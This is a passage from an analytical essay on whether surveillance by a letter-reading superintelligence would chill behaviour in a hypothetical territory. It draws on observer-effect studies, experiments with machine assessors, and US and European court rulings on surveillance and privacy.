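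Defenders of the effect can point to experiments that showed it only under certain conditions. In one, it appeared in men but not in women. In another, it appeared when few people were nearby, and in a third, when many were. *Is the watching-eye effect a fluke?* identifies the number of bystanders as the factor most likely to bias the results. But researchers who divide their participants in enough ways will find an effect in some group by chance, and Northover warns in an article for SPSP that other teams have rarely reproduced these conditions. A second paper by Northover, Pedersen and colleagues reports four more experiments, in which pictures of eyes had no effect on people's moral judgements.

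Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019), in *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?*, studied bad behaviour instead of good and reached a different answer. They looked for experiments on acts such as littering, cheating, lying and bicycle theft. In 15 experiments with 2,035 participants, pictures of eyes reduced the risk of antisocial behaviour by 35 per cent. If 20 people in 100 would drop litter without the pictures, about 13 would do so with them.

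They had expected the two kinds of behaviour to differ, because generosity does less for a person's reputation than people assume. They cite experiments by Klein and Epley in which participants read about a man who had paid less than the suggested price for a charity concert ticket, the suggested price, or more. Participants thought better of him for paying the suggested price than for paying less, but no better for paying extra. But being seen dropping litter reliably makes a bad impression. A reflex that protects people's reputations should therefore prevent bad behaviour more reliably than it encourages generosity.

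The argument is plausible, and if it is right, watching should deter more than it inspires. But 15 experiments is a small number, and researchers often leave disappointing results unpublished. Dear and colleagues searched privately for unpublished work but, unlike Northover's team, issued no public call for it, so their estimate may be too high.

Both reviews also left out a study in which Nettle and his colleagues put pictures of eyes near an honesty box in a coffee room. In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle (2022) objects that the review of generosity excluded settings like this one. He accepts that the effect may be fragile and short-lived in laboratory games, but thinks it could still be real in such places, and he wants replications there. Dear and colleagues excluded the coffee-room study because the total in the box doesn't show whether more people paid or the same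 people paid more.

None of this casts doubt on the hospital results. Northover assumes that people behave differently when they know somebody is watching, and questions only whether a picture has the same effect. The weak results are mildly encouraging for the territory. A superintelligence that reads copies of letters has no visible presence, so it would rarely set off a reflex that depends on seeing eyes.

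### When watching makes people cautious

Patients benefit from more hand cleaning, but experiments that count only whether people follow a rule can't detect harms such as the lecturer's students losing his course. To find such harms, we have to look at work that requires judgement, where the best decision may look odd to an outsider.

De Masi and colleagues discuss hospitals that record the treatment of critically ill children so that AI systems can document and assess it. They cite interviews with staff at a trauma centre that reviewed its own videos. The recordings affected how staff made decisions, limited the emotions they showed, and changed how they held one another to account. In a separate survey, about half of the physicians opposed recording their consultations, citing a fear of lawsuits.

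De Masi and colleagues worry that clinicians who know about the recording may avoid unconventional but appropriate treatments, or prefer whatever will look good in the record. The lecturer who turns away a trusted student because her messages look bad would be making the same choice. They are arguing for a position, though, and don't count the treatments that doctors changed or abandoned. Interviews can show that some people feel this pressure, but not how often it changes what they do.

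De Masi and colleagues also describe hospitals where teams film themselves, keep the footage and review it together to improve their work. According to research they cite, the same cameras can serve as surveillance from above or as a tool for the people they record, depending on who runs the process. If so, people's caution comes more from what they expect to happen to the recording than from being filmed. The protected territory is closer to surveillance from above, since the superintelligence holds the record and nobody there can review it.

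Evidence from monitoring at work is also hard to interpret. De Masi and colleagues cite a study that links management by algorithm with chronic stress and a sense of powerlessness. But the companies studied also rate their workers and restrict what they can do, and workers may be reacting to that while caring little about being recorded. As with Bentham's prison, nobody can tell how much of the reaction comes from the watching itself. The experiment in Jena came much closer to isolating that effect.

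Without a direct measurement of lost courses, we can only estimate the loss from effects measured elsewhere. Imagine that the territory's lecturers could offer 1,000 courses on machine learning, and would offer 800 of them if nobody were watching. If observation reduced the odds of offering each course by the average factor of 1.21, they would offer about 768. If lecturers were as responsive as staff in the teaching hospital, with a factor of 2.9, they would offer only about 580. The first estimate is a loss of 32 courses, close to the 40 that would be lost in a 5 per cent fall, on the scale of the Wikipedia results. The second is a much larger loss, but it assumes that people give up a permitted activity as readily as they perform a required one, and preparing a course takes far more work than washing hands.

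### While the watcher stays

Unlike an auditor who eventually leaves the ward, the superintelligence stays in the territory permanently, so people's caution could fade or build up over the years.

It is fairly clear that the effect of being watched fades soon after the observer leaves. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues recorded more than 365,000 uses of hand dispensers on two transplant wards in Toronto. Staff cleaned their hands 9.86 times an hour in the room nearest the auditor, compared with 3.98 times without an auditor. The increase was smaller further away and lasted no more than an hour after the auditor left. In a study by Rahe and colleagues, hand cleaning fell back to its old level as soon as the student observer left. Staff had evidently learned nothing from the observation, since they already knew how to clean their hands and just did it less often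 afterward.

People in the territory might recover more slowly, because they couldn't see the superintelligence leave and would need time to rebuild whatever they had given up.

It is harder to learn what happens while observation continues. The Jena experiment offers some evidence, because the staff knew that the dispensers recorded hand hygiene and had worked with them for about nine months before the study began. They were therefore still under a kind of permanent observation when the student left the room, yet they cleaned their hands on fewer than a fifth of the occasions when they should have. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports a similar contrast over four years in an intensive care unit in São Paulo. Human observers recorded compliance of 56 per cent in one phase and 65 per cent in another, while a system that ran day and night recorded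 40 per cent when no human observer was present.

So a visible person could still make a large difference even under permanent counting. These studies can't show whether the counters improved people's conduct at first and then lost their influence, or never had any. The dispensers in Jena also couldn't distinguish between members of staff, so nobody could trace a missed occasion to the person responsible. A superintelligence that reads signed letters could tell who wrote each one. Whether it also matters that the counter is a machine is a separate question.

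Studies with cameras give more direct evidence that people get used to observation. Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, reviewed 28 studies with 2,586 participants. In the nine studies they could combine, 15 per cent of people said they had changed their behaviour because of the camera, with a margin of error from 8 to 23 per cent. About half of the participants noticed the camera, and about a fifth had concerns about it. In six of the studies, people reportedly became more comfortable and reacted less the longer they were filmed, and some participants said they had forgotten the camera was there.

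The evidence is weak, as Herath and colleagues stress. Most of it consists of people's own accounts, and the studies differed so much that an average of 15 per cent describes few of them. The few studies that measured behaviour directly had mixed results. Cameras seemed to change how long doctors spent on part of a colonoscopy and how quickly people completed a search task, but not how often people blinked or how many mistakes they made putting on protective equipment. Volunteers in a study also have little to fear from the footage.

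Other results also suggest that the effects of being watched fade. One of the experiments with pictures of eyes found an effect only when participants saw the eyes briefly, and Preibusch found that people soon gave up the privacy measures they had adopted after the Snowden disclosures. But McCambridge and colleagues found two studies in which the effects of taking part in research lasted beyond six months. In both, researchers questioned the same people repeatedly, and each round would have reminded participants of the study. The superintelligence never interrupts anyone, but elections, anniversaries of the agreement and arguments about renewing it would remind people from time to time that it is watching.

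All this evidence of fading concerns reactions that people have to keep up, such as being careful in front of a camera, and after a while their attention lapses. The lecturer decided only once to teach bridge design, and the decision stands without further effort. After five years he might truthfully say that he has forgotten about the superintelligence and hasn't changed his behaviour this year. A survey like those in the camera studies would count him as used to being watched, although the course on machine learning still doesn't exist.

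In this way the loss could grow even as people become less uncomfortable. If nobody teaches the course for ten years, the territory will have fewer people able to teach it, and younger lecturers may never think of offering it. They would not be acting out of fear, and would not think they were holding back. This is an argument, not a finding, because experiments that compare one hour with the next can't detect a change that takes a generation. A fair test would need a similar territory without a watcher, or at least a record of what people taught before the agreement.

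The measurements of size are therefore much better than the measurements of duration:

| Who was observed | Design | Size of the change | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers at the Hawthorne factory | Lighting experiments, reanalysed from the original records | 3 to 4% more output, or none under stricter controls | Unclear, because seasons and trends obscure it |
| People who knew that someone was observing or studying them | Eight studies of mixed design, combined | Odds of the act 1.21 times as high | Mostly short; two of all 19 studies in the review found effects beyond six months |
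| Staff in hospital hallways | Dispensers in and out of an auditor's sight | 3.75 uses per dispenser per hour against 1.48 | Began after the auditor arrived |
| Intensive care staff in Jena | Sessions with a student observer against the rest of the shift | 21 uses per hour against 8 | Absent in the rest of the shift, despite permanent counters |
| Transplant ward staff in Toronto | Hours with and without an auditor | 9.86 uses per hour against 3.98 in the nearest room | Gone after the first hour |
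| Staff in a second German intensive care unit | Same rooms on days with and without an observer | 3.9 uses per patient per hour against 2.6 | Ended when the observer left |
| People shown pictures of eyes | Three meta-analyses of experiments | No significant change in generosity; 35% lower risk of antisocial behaviour | One experiment found an effect only from a brief view |
| Research participants on camera | Nine studies, mostly self-reports, combined | 15% said they had changed their behaviour | Weaker with longer filming, by participants' own accounts |

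## Does it matter that the watcher is a machine, and a superhuman one?

The hospital staff in Jena cleaned their hands when a student was watching, but mostly ignored being counted by the dispensers day and night. Perhaps people care what other people think of them but don't much care what a machine records. If so, the ten million people in the territory may mind the superintelligence less than they would mind a human censor with the same access. But the comparison may not hold, because a superintelligence, unlike a dispenser, can understand the letters it reads.

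In experiments where machines listen, grade or learn, people have sometimes become franker and sometimes more guarded. Much seems to depend on what they think the machine will do with what it learns about them.

### Confiding in a machine

In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) interviewed people about their health through an animated character on a screen. They told some participants that an AI ran the character, and others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing its lines. In both groups, software actually ran the character in some sessions and a hidden person ran it in the rest. Afterwards, participants filled in questionnaires about how much they had feared the interviewer's judgement and how hard they had tried to look good.

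Participants who believed the AI ran the character scored 16.5 for fear of judgement, against 18.6 for those who believed the colleague did. For trying to look good, the scores were 56.3 and 59.8. Who really ran the character made no significant difference to either score. The experiment directly supports the idea that people respond to what they believe about the watcher, whatever it is actually doing.

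The effect is probably smaller than the paper reports. Gratch and colleagues give the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary), but their averages and standard errors imply about 0.4. They also dropped 85 of the 239 people they recruited, mostly for later giving the wrong answer about who had controlled the character, which may have made the two groups less alike. A questionnaire about fear also doesn't measure what people revealed, but USC Today, the university's news site, reports that people in the study were also more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human observer was listening.

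Gratch and colleagues cite an older review by Weisband and Kiesler, which found that people disclose more to computers than in traditional interviews, especially about illegal or shameful things. Weisband and Kiesler thought this was because answers seem to "disappear" into the computer. People in the territory could not have that impression, because their agreement provides for a superintelligence that reads everything. The lecturer would relax only if he felt that a superintelligence, unlike a colleague in the next room, was nobody in particular. We can't learn whether he would from an experiment with a scripted character.

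Chatbots are a better guide because they understand much of what people tell them, and people still confide in them. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), one student describes telling ChatGPT fears that would be hard to share even with a close friend, and another had noticed friends and family doing the same. But in a survey for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 37 per cent of people who used chatbots in their leisure time said they didn't use them with sensitive information. Only about a tenth of those surveyed rejected the idea that companies use their conversations to improve the systems, so many of those who confide must at least suspect that someone keeps what they write.

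But people open a chatbot because they want something from it, and they can close it when the conversation turns personal. The superintelligence gives the lecturer nothing in return for reading his mail, and he can't make it stop.

Some of people's unease about machines is about the humans behind them. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) quotes a user who advised others not to type anything private into Bard, then Google's chatbot, because a notice said that human reviewers processed the conversations. De Masi and colleagues, writing about AI recording in children's emergency care, describe clinicians as having two audiences, the family in the room and an unseen institution behind the camera. The same recording may be used for training, quality review and AI development. Clinicians who saw benefits in reviewing video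 still worried that someone would later judge decisions they had made in a hurry.

They had good reason to think about who else might watch. The superintelligence in the territory passes nothing on, so people who trusted it not to share their letters would have one less reason for caution than they would under human inspectors. The experiment with the animated character supports this prediction fairly well, but not the further claim that people would altogether forget that it was reading their letters.

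A listener that embarrasses people less might also restrain them less. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) cites a coin-tossing experiment in which people were more likely to cheat when they reported to a machine than to a person. *The art of compensation*, a study of teams that mix people and AI agents, cites a review of more than 90 experiments which concluded that people behave more selfishly when some of the other players are artificial. Shame may therefore do little to keep the engineer out of her cannery, but she has a stronger reason to stay out, because the superintelligence can read her electricity meter and doesn't have to rely on her word, as the machine in the coin-tossing experiment did.

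### Being graded by a machine

People become less comfortable when the machine is there to judge them. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) compared human and AI watchers in four experiments. In two of them, students met on Zoom to think up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" supposedly monitored and evaluated them. The feed was a Zoom account the researchers had made. After three minutes, the watcher told each group that it wasn't producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone for five minutes on attractions for the park.

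In the first of these experiments, with 157 students, those watched by the AI came up with 6.1 attractions on average, and those watched by the assistant came up with 8.4. When researchers invited comments on the study, 31 per cent of the AI group criticised the surveillance, compared with 7 per cent of the other group. The assistant, unlike the AI, had spoken her message aloud and left the room in between, so the researchers matched the two conditions and repeated the experiment with 117 people. The AI group still produced fewer ideas, 6.2 against 7.7, and rated their autonomy lower, at 3.9 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale.

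These experiments had no unwatched group, so they show that an AI watcher had a worse effect than a human one, but not how much either reduced the number of ideas students came up with. Both watchers also interrupted the students to tell them off, so some of the irritation may have been at the reprimand rather than at being watched. The superintelligence never speaks to anyone, so it wouldn't cause that part of the irritation.

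Schlund and Zitek suggest that people expect an algorithm to miss the context of what they do, so they feel they must behave in ways it can't misread. They quote a student who said she tried to become "like a mannequin" during software-monitored exams. She shared the lecturer's fear of being mistaken for a violator. The data only partly support this explanation. In the second Zoom experiment, the loss of autonomy could statistically account for the extra complaints but not for participants producing fewer ideas.

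The purpose of the watching also mattered. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine selling products by telephone while either a person or an algorithm analysed a sample of their calls. If the analysis was meant to evaluate them, they expected less autonomy under the algorithm (2.5) than under the person (2.9). If it was meant to help them improve, the gap disappeared, and both groups expected more autonomy than they did under evaluation. This is discouraging for the territory, because verification is a kind of evaluation. The superintelligence can't present its watching as a way to help people improve, because the guarantee forbids it to advise anyone.

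### Performing for a machine

People who are being watched may hold back. They may also try to look like whatever they think the watcher prefers, and they can be wrong about what a machine prefers.

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, most of whom had to describe themselves to an assessor. One study included a group that described themselves with no mention of an assessor, which Schlund and Zitek's experiments lacked. On a seven-point scale of how analytically they approach tasks, that group averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. Both kinds of assessor changed how people described themselves, and the AI's effect was more than twice as large. In an exploratory analysis, people facing the AI also described themselves as less creative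 and less willing to take risks than people facing a human did.

They did this because they assumed that an AI values logic over intuition. Goergen and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the assumption. In a later study, 2,370 people ranked eight of their own qualities, four analytical and four intuitive. Participants again ranked the analytical ones higher when the assessor was an algorithm than when it was a person. Writing down a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition reversed the effect, and participants who did this first ranked the analytical qualities lower than people did for a human assessor.

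A further study added a person who would make the final decision after an AI had done the first stages. This reduced the effect but did not remove it, so giving a human the final decision may not fully undo the machine's influence.

Job applicants want to please their assessor, while most people in the territory only want the superintelligence to leave them alone. The lecturer still has to guess what it looks for, with less information than the applicants had. He may write duller letters if he imagines a cold machine that distrusts curiosity, but he may not change a word if he imagines one that understands jokes. The general claim that people adjust their conduct to their beliefs about the machine has good support, but we can only guess which beliefs ten million people would settle on.

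People also change their behaviour when they think a machine is learning from it. Treiman and colleagues' 2023 experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Some participants saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. In the first experiment, with 213 people, those who were training the AI refused more unfair offers than those who had heard nothing about training. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistic. In the second experiment, participants who knew that only other people would face the AI they trained refused unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face it themselves.

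The stakes were tiny, since refusing an unfair offer cost participants at most 15 cents, and their motive is uncertain. WashU's article on the later work, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, quotes Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, as saying that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all. A follow-up of three experiments, *Do people think fast or slow when training AI*, tested whether people would quickly refuse unfair offers or make a calculated decision to accept them, and found that they refused.

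The change in behaviour also lasted after the reason for it had gone. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) invited participants back after five such experiments and told them that the AI would no longer learn from their choices. Those who had trained it before kept behaving as they had during the training, which Kool and his colleagues call a habit. If the same thing happens in the territory, people might not go back to writing letters as they used to, even if the superintelligence stopped reading them and convinced everyone that it had stopped.

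These results suggest that people who believe a superintelligence forms its picture of humanity from their mail might try to improve that picture. They might be kinder in writing than in person, or refuse a bad bargain on principle. Neither deterrence nor chilling describes this response. People would have lost no option or liberty, but the watching would have changed how they live. We can't tell from a six-minute game whether they would keep this up for years, for a superintelligence that never asked them to teach it anything.

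### Working out what nobody wrote down

So far the machine has only had what people gave it. A superintelligence could also infer what they left out, so omitting the sensitive parts, the usual defence against someone reading their letters, would protect them less.

Suppose that one person in about a thousand privately wants parliament to abandon the agreement. This is a lawful opinion. The lecturer holds it, and he is careful never to put it in writing. But people who hold it differ slightly from everyone else in many small ways. They may subscribe to a certain magazine, or find excuses to miss the anniversary celebrations. The effect of each clue follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

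odds afterwards = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Each L is how many times more likely a clue is if the person holds the opinion than if they don't. The odds start at about 1 to 1,000. Suppose each clue is twice as likely for someone who shares the lecturer's opinion, and the clues are independent. A human reader would learn almost nothing from any one clue. Ten clues multiply the odds by 1,024, to about even. Twenty multiply them by more than a million, which raises the chance that he holds the opinion to 99.9 per cent.

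Suppose he suspects that he is giving himself away and suppresses five of the twenty clues. With the remaining fifteen, the chance is still 97 per cent. He would have to suppress ten to bring it down to 50 per cent, and he doesn't know which of his habits are clues.

His silence can also count against him. Suppose 90 per cent of the agreement's supporters say something favourable about it in a letter during a year, and only 30 per cent of its opponents do. A year without such a remark is then seven times as likely from an opponent as from a supporter. He could avoid this by praising the agreement, but he would have to be as convincing as a supporter. He also can't control what his sister writes about him.

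The example makes inference look easier than it is, because real clues overlap. Someone who subscribes to the magazine will probably also quote from it, so learning both facts tells you little more than learning one. Some secrets leave no trace at all, and even a superintelligence can't extract information from letters and meter readings that don't contain it. The principle is sound, but we can only guess how much a superintelligence could learn about a careful person.

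Weaker versions of this already exist. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) lists components of present state surveillance, including social network analysis, which maps who is connected to whom, and analysis of the sentiment in people's messages. It also describes reports of facial recognition at checkpoints. These accounts describe what the tools do but don't measure how people under surveillance behave.

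Some users of today's AI systems already worry about what these systems can infer about them. In *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), people in romantic relationships with chatbots describe keeping separate accounts or taking on another persona. Some fear that the AI combines information about them from several platforms. If it did, separate accounts would protect them only until the AI linked two of the accounts to the same person.

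In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a study of women who ask chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, nine participants worried about government access to such conversations. One imagined having a miscarriage and a system concluding that she'd had an abortion. Others saw little risk, partly because they didn't consider the subject sensitive.

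A superintelligence would be much less likely to make that mistake, but a woman who really had an abortion and had told nobody would be more exposed.

If people could no longer hide their opinions by leaving them out of what they write, some might stop trying. If the superintelligence will know the lecturer's opinion anyway, he gains nothing by keeping it out of his letters, and he may as well write what he thinks. Others might change more than what they write. Under a human censor, the lecturer can keep his opinion and his friends as long as he is careful on paper. If the superintelligence can infer his opinion from his friends, he has a reason to drop them, and perhaps to avoid the books that would lead him to such opinions. The first response would make the chilling effect smaller than the one Wikipedia's readers showed, and the second would extend it to more parts of people's lives. We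 can't tell from the experiments with machine listeners and judges which response to expect, because in all of them people could still control what the machine learned.

### A reader that never looks away

Human watchers get tired or go home, and people make use of the gaps. Staff on the transplant wards in Toronto went back to their usual habits within an hour of the auditor leaving. People in the territory get no such break from the superintelligence, and they aren't told how closely it is watching on a given day.

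In the version of the self-censorship model with proportional punishment, partial surveillance lets some people go a little beyond the limit. Daymude and colleagues show that constant attention, or perfect surveillance in the model, removes this middle group. Every further step beyond the limit then brings the same certain punishment, ψ, and the same gain, β, so a person whose boldness is greater than the severity does everything they want, and everyone else retreats to the limit. In the earlier example, the people who cut back to about 0.27 under half surveillance would cut back to the limit of 0.2.

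If the lecturer is timid and thinks the limit is stricter than it is, he might slip a class on neural networks into his course on bridges when no one is watching, but he would leave it out under constant attention. The model predicts this because it assumes that people keep the watcher in mind whenever they act, but studies of cameras suggest that many people gradually forget about them.

At least one person found it harder to forget. *I, Robot* (2025) is a first-person account of using an AI speech aid that turned typed text into conversation, kept a log of it and learned from it. Over the first two weeks, the writer noticed more self-censorship, both in small talk in a bar and in late-night conversations with a close friend. The writer held back phrases that felt authentic so the system wouldn't learn them and bring them up later.

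This is the closest parallel to the lecturer's letters in recent work on AI, because the log covered ordinary life instead of a single task. But it is one person's diary, and the machine spoke for its user. A superintelligence that never repeats anything gives people less reason to worry about how their words will come back to them. Some people in the territory would probably react this way, but there is no basis yet for saying how many.

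Outside technology, the nearest parallel to the superintelligence is an all-seeing god. Believers already live with a watcher that never looks away and knows what they leave unsaid, and they can't check whether it is paying attention. If such belief changed their conduct even when no human could find out, that would suggest that a watcher can affect people without a face or a visible presence.

The parallel fails on the most important point, because a god who watches usually also has commandments and may reward or punish. The territory's agreement tells people that their watcher cares about one offence and will ignore all the others. Believers also tend to belong to communities that teach and enforce the same rules, so a difference between them and other people could come from the community. Researchers can get round this problem by telling a random half of a group that an invisible being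 is in the room, but they can't easily rule out that participants assume the being disapproves of cheating and could do something about it. Using religion to predict how the lecturer would live under the superintelligence is therefore still guesswork.

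## Is watching interference when nothing changes?

Suppose the lecturer teaches machine learning after all, and everyone else in the territory writes, votes and quarrels as they would if nobody were reading. The superintelligence still has a copy of every letter, and the only dispute left is whether having those copies counts as interference.

Judges have faced similar disputes about government surveillance. American judges have turned away people who complained mainly of fearing surveillance, while European judges have found that surveillance can interfere with people's privacy without inconveniencing them. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the judges were often answering different questions. An American court first asks whether the person suing has standing, which requires an injury, and only then considers whether the surveillance is lawful. European courts also limit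 who may complain, but once they accept a complaint, they decide whether the government has interfered with a right and, if so, whether it had a good enough reason. None of these courts has authority over a superintelligence, so their rulings are useful here only as arguments.

### Injury in American courts

After the US Army helped put down disorders in Detroit in 1967, it began collecting information about civilian political activity. Most of this came from newspapers and other publications. Agents also went to public meetings and noted who spoke and how many people came. The Army kept the reports in a computer data bank in Maryland. A group of activists sued, claiming that the system's existence discouraged them from speaking and organising. They did not claim that the Army had done anything to them in particular.

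The U.S. Supreme Court rejected their case, *Laird v. Tatum*, by five votes to four in 1972. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that a chilling effect can violate the Constitution. But in the earlier cases he reviewed, the government had been regulating, forbidding or compelling something. In one, public employees had to swear an oath so vague that conscientious people avoided anything that might break it. The Army's system gave nobody any orders, and Burger held that a "subjective 'chill'" was no substitute for a specific harm or the threat of one. He called the ruling narrow and gave no opinion on whether the Army should have been collecting the information.

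The activists had also weakened their case. Their lawyer admitted that they were not "cowed and chilled" themselves, and said they represented millions of less courageous Americans. Burger replied that people can't sue over injuries to others. This is a problem for any lawsuit about chilling effects. A lecturer bold enough to sue the superintelligence would probably be bold enough to teach his course, while one who had quietly switched to bridge design would be unlikely to want the attention a lawsuit brings.

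In his dissent, Justice William Douglas argued that the strong should be able to speak for the timid in cases about free expression. If people could sue only after losing a job or a reputation, he wrote, the courts would in practice be unable to review surveillance. He also disputed Burger's account of the facts. He said Army agents had infiltrated political groups, posed as journalists and students, and exchanged reports with the FBI, the CIA and local police. Gossip from Army reports, he said, had reached the files officials used for security clearances. If he was right, the Army did much more than observe, so this part of his dissent would not apply to a superintelligence that only reads.

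Burger's reasoning could help the lecturer more than it helped the activists. The Army was not enforcing any rule against them, whereas the superintelligence reads in order to enforce a ban that applies to everyone in the territory. A lecturer who can't tell how far the ban extends is in much the same position as the employees faced with the vague oath. But the reasoning would help him only if he had given something up. If he is teaching the course as planned, he can't claim a chilling effect and would have to argue that the reading itself is an injury.

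The U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) came closer to that question. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They expected the government to pick up their own calls and emails with foreign contacts. Some said they had given up certain conversations or would have to travel to speak in person. The Court again ruled five to four that the challengers lacked standing.

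Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, counted five things that would have to happen before the law injured anyone in the group. The government would have to target one of the group's contacts and choose to use this law instead of its other powers. A special court would have to approve, the interception would have to succeed, and the intercepted messages would have to include one of the group's. He held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", though he noted that the Court had sometimes accepted a substantial risk. The standard is hard to meet, because even if each step had a 90 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five would be only 59 per cent.

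The majority also refused to count the precautions as injuries, because otherwise anyone could gain standing by buying a plane ticket. It added that the group already had reason to take many of the same precautions before 2008. One of the lawyers said he knew the government had monitored thousands of communications involving his client. According to Alito, the four dissenters, led by Justice Stephen Breyer, relied heavily on this statement, but the monitoring had taken place under an older law.

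In the territory, no such chain of guesses is necessary, because everyone knows that the superintelligence reads every message. The majority in *Clapper* also seems to have treated interception as an injury that the group had failed to prove, not as harmless. The American cases therefore give the superintelligence a weaker defence than their outcomes suggest, because they mostly concern people who could not show that anyone had read their messages, or who complained about files made largely from public sources.

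### A law the government had not used against them

Secrecy worked against the American plaintiffs because they couldn't prove what the government was hiding. In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights treated secrecy as a reason to hear the case. Five German lawyers had challenged a law called the G 10, which let the authorities open people's mail and listen to their calls without always telling them afterwards. The government objected that the lawyers were asking for a general review of the law based on a "purely hypothetical possibility". It later told the judges that it had never used the law to watch any of the lawyers.

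The judges said this made no difference to whether the lawyers could complain. If people had to prove that someone had watched them, a government could take away their right to privacy by keeping them unaware of the violation. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the same difficulty in *Clapper* but still required the plaintiffs to prove their own injury. Alito wrote that if the government had to reveal in court whether it was watching them, a terrorist could find out whether he was under surveillance by filing a lawsuit.

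After allowing the German lawyers to bring their case, the European Court of Human Rights found that the "mere existence" of the law interfered with their privacy. The law threatened everyone it might apply to with surveillance, and this threat restricted their freedom to communicate. In a later case, the applicants again could not show that anyone had intercepted their messages, and the court repeated that such a threat is an interference whatever the authorities actually do.

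The judges' finding is stronger than their argument for it. The German government disputed the lawyers' right to complain but not that the law interfered with privacy, so nobody argued the opposite. The judges also assumed that a menace restrains communication. If ten million people know about the reading and write the same letters anyway, it is unclear what the menace has restrained. One could answer that exposure to such a power makes people worse off even if it doesn't inhibit them. *Klass* is compatible with that view, but the judges didn't argue for it.

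The lawyers still lost, because European human rights law permits an interference with privacy if it has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for a purpose such as national security. The judges found that the G 10 met these conditions. Officials could watch only specific suspects and their contacts, had to renew the order every three months to continue, and had to destroy documents they no longer needed. Two independent bodies supervised them. The law did not allow general surveillance of the population, which the superintelligence carries out in the territory.

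### Copies that inconvenience nobody

Five years later, a census in the same country raised a question closer to the one about the territory, because it covered everyone. The law required people to answer or pay a fine. The German Federal Constitutional Court (1983) heard complaints before officials had collected any answers, partly because they were about to apply the law to all citizens within a very short time.

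Some people complained that questions about their housing violated the constitutional protection of the home, but the judges disagreed. The protection bars officials from entering people's houses or putting listening devices in them, but not from gathering information without going in. A superintelligence that reads copies would respect the protection of the home in this sense, however much it learned about what went on inside.

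But the judges also recognised a right to informational self-determination, which in principle lets people decide who learns their personal details and how those details are used. They reasoned that someone who can't tell what others know about him will avoid standing out. He may stay away from a demonstration if he expects the authorities to record who came. This harms everyone, because a democracy needs citizens who take part. The judges did not treat the right as absolute, and they accepted most of the census on condition that the legislature added further safeguards.

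The judges' reasoning implies that the superintelligence infringes a right of the people in the territory even if they never notice, because they no longer decide who reads their letters. It is less clear that the right matters if nothing changes. The judges defended it mainly by predicting that people without it would behave less freely, but in this version of the example people behave as freely as before. A defender of the right could reply that a rule against a common danger protects everyone, including people the danger doesn't reach. A driver who runs a red light at an empty crossroads, for example, has still broken a rule worth having. The danger is a good reason to have the rule, but it doesn't show that this driver hurt anyone.

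A European directive required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when, and from where, for between six months and two years, but did not let them keep the content of the messages. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that keeping these records was itself an interference with privacy, whether or not the information was sensitive or anyone had been "inconvenienced in any way". The court did not rely on any prediction about behaviour.

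They also thought the records might affect how people used their phones, but the finding of interference did not depend on that effect. This is the clearest statement from any of these courts that watching can interfere when nothing changes. It resembles Critch's account of boundaries, in which copying a private letter counts as a leak even if nothing ever comes back across the boundary.

The European Court of Human Rights later summarized the EU case in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. According to that summary, the judges in the EU case counted the authorities' access to the records as a further interference. They also thought that storing and using the records without telling people would probably make those people feel constantly watched, and they found the directive disproportionate.

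*Big Brother Watch* concerned British agencies that intercepted communications in bulk. Campaign groups and journalists brought the case after the Snowden disclosures. According to the American Society of International Law, they believed from the nature of the programmes that the agencies had probably intercepted some of their messages. A similar belief had not been enough in *Clapper*. In its final ruling in 2021, the European court divided bulk interception into stages. The Data Brief's *Bulk intercept of electronic communications violates right to privacy* (2021) lists these as interception and initial storage, filtering, examination, and continued storage and use. The right to privacy applies at every stage, and the interference grows with each one.

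Britain lost because its safeguards were too weak. The European Court of Human Rights noted, among other faults, that nobody independent of the government authorised the interception. But the barrister Milford (2021) points out that the judges considered bulk interception compatible with human rights in principle, and left governments a good deal of freedom to decide what kind of system they needed.

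The stages make sense for an intelligence agency, which collects far more than its staff can read. Most messages go no further than a computer's filter, so most people experience only the mildest interference. A superintelligence may understand a letter while copying it. If so, all ten million people would be at the examination stage all the time, and European judges would presumably consider the interference much more serious than any they have ruled on. They would still have to weigh it against the danger of a rival superintelligence, which is also greater than the dangers governments have cited in these cases.

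### When one state spies on another

The right to privacy belongs to individuals, but the superintelligence made its promise to a community that governs itself. The closest legal rule forbids states to intervene in each other's affairs. The International Court of Justice applied it in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), after the United States had armed and trained rebels against Nicaragua's government. The judges held that intervention requires coercion over matters a state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political and economic system. Arming rebels was a clear case. Reading another government's mail doesn't force it to do anything, so lawyers don't usually count spying by itself as intervention.

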